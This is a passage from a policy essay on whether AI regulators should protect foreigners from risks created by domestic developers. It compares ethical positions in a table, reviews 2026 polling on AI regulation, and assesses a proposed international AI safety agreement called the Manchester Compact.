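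One could extend this rule to foreigners, as Dana, Rowell and Wexler would. In the regulator example, the safeguards cost $15 billion more than they are worth to American citizens, or about $45 per person. If Americans would pay that much on average to prevent 9,500 foreign deaths, the government could require the safeguards without asking more of its citizens than they would accept.

The rule is less suitable for foreigners than for the future people it was designed for. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to complain that we left them unprotected, but a living Bolivian can complain that an American company is endangering her.

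Acceptability still matters in practice, because a government that imposes a very unpopular rule may lose the next election, and its successor may repeal the rule. An official who thinks the voters are wrong therefore has a reason to persuade them, and to choose the forms of protection they are most likely to support.

### What each position asks of a regulator

An AI regulator that wants to protect foreigners can count their deaths in its analysis, cap the risk that developers may impose, notify and consult other governments, or give outsiders a voice. The table applies each position to these four measures:

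| Position | Count foreign deaths | Cap the risk | Notify and consult | Give outsiders a voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic objection | If voters want it | To protect citizens | If it helps citizens | No |
| Limits on what voters may authorise | Leaves open | Yes | Leaves open | Not enough alone |
| All-affected principle | Through their votes | If the wider electorate wants it | As a minimum | Yes, ideally a vote |
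| All-subjected principle | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Only on laws that bind them |
| States as trustees | Yes, at some weight | Leaves open | Probably | Probably a hearing |
| Citizens as members of humanity | Indirectly | For shared dangers | To encourage the same in return | Not required |
| What citizens would accept | At what they would pay | If it is worth the cost | If it is worth the cost | Not required |

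Officials can enforce a cap without agreeing on w, which is an advantage over counting. But it is hard to choose the level of the cap and then measure a risk on which experts disagree.

States already have a legal duty to notify and consult other states about some hazards, and doing so requires no change to the electorate. Governments could also give foreign individuals a modest say at first, such as the chance to comment on proposed rules. American agencies already accept comments from anyone, but an agency that counts only domestic effects has little reason to act on those from foreigners.

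### What Americans told pollsters

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, want more regulation of AI, while 12 percent want less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies.

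Respondents in several polls come close to endorsing a cap. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82 percent of likely voters wanted developers to prove that they can control an AI smarter than people before they build one. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its result deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the other polls.

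Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9 percent want the government to put speed first if that means weaker rules on safety and data security. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A government that refused safeguards to get ahead of other countries could not easily claim that voters had asked it to.

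Opinion about working with other countries is less clear. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. But *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to other ways of governing AI, even though they also considered American dominance very important. The two surveys asked different questions, and many people may want the United States to dominate in AI and still trust an international body to govern it.

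We cannot infer w from any of these answers, because someone who cared only about Americans could give every one of them. Concern for Americans can still help foreigners. In the poll that Labow (2026) reports for the research centre AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Keeping American AI under control also makes a Bolivian safer, though protecting American jobs does nothing for her.

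These polls are also poor guides to how much people would pay. Support for a policy often falls once people learn its price, as it did when Nair and Peyton told Americans what a vaccine agreement would cost each household.

People also don't necessarily trust politicians to carry out their wishes. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Navigator Research found that they most trust independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate it. That would benefit foreigners if the experts counted deaths abroad, but experts usually follow an elected government's instructions.

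People in other countries want protection too. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), which a pro-regulation campaign commissioned, found that 69 percent of Australians would choose strict rules over minimal ones. Their government can regulate what companies sell in Australia, but not how they train models in California. Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) surveyed 36,405 adults in 34 countries and found that most want nations to cooperate against common threats, even if their own country must compromise on some interests.

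### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign the compact at a summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

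- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would help most by limiting risk and sharing information. Human control could serve as a cap on risk if the signatories agreed that nobody may release a system that people can't stop, and incident reports would warn foreign governments of danger. But the proposed compact sets no numerical limit, doesn't require governments to count foreign deaths and gives outsiders no say in what a source state permits.

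The American government may not want such an agreement. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That might reassure some of the Americans who elected him, but people abroad can't replace him if he is wrong.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. This makes some sense, because most of the danger to British people comes from developers abroad. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is partly a source state, and it can regulate companies in its own territory without the G20's permission.

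Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections, and elected governments answer only to their own voters. Bolivia is not in the G20, but Britain could invite it to the summit, as hosts often do with non-members. Britain could also let countries without frontier developers help draft the compact before asking them to rely on it.
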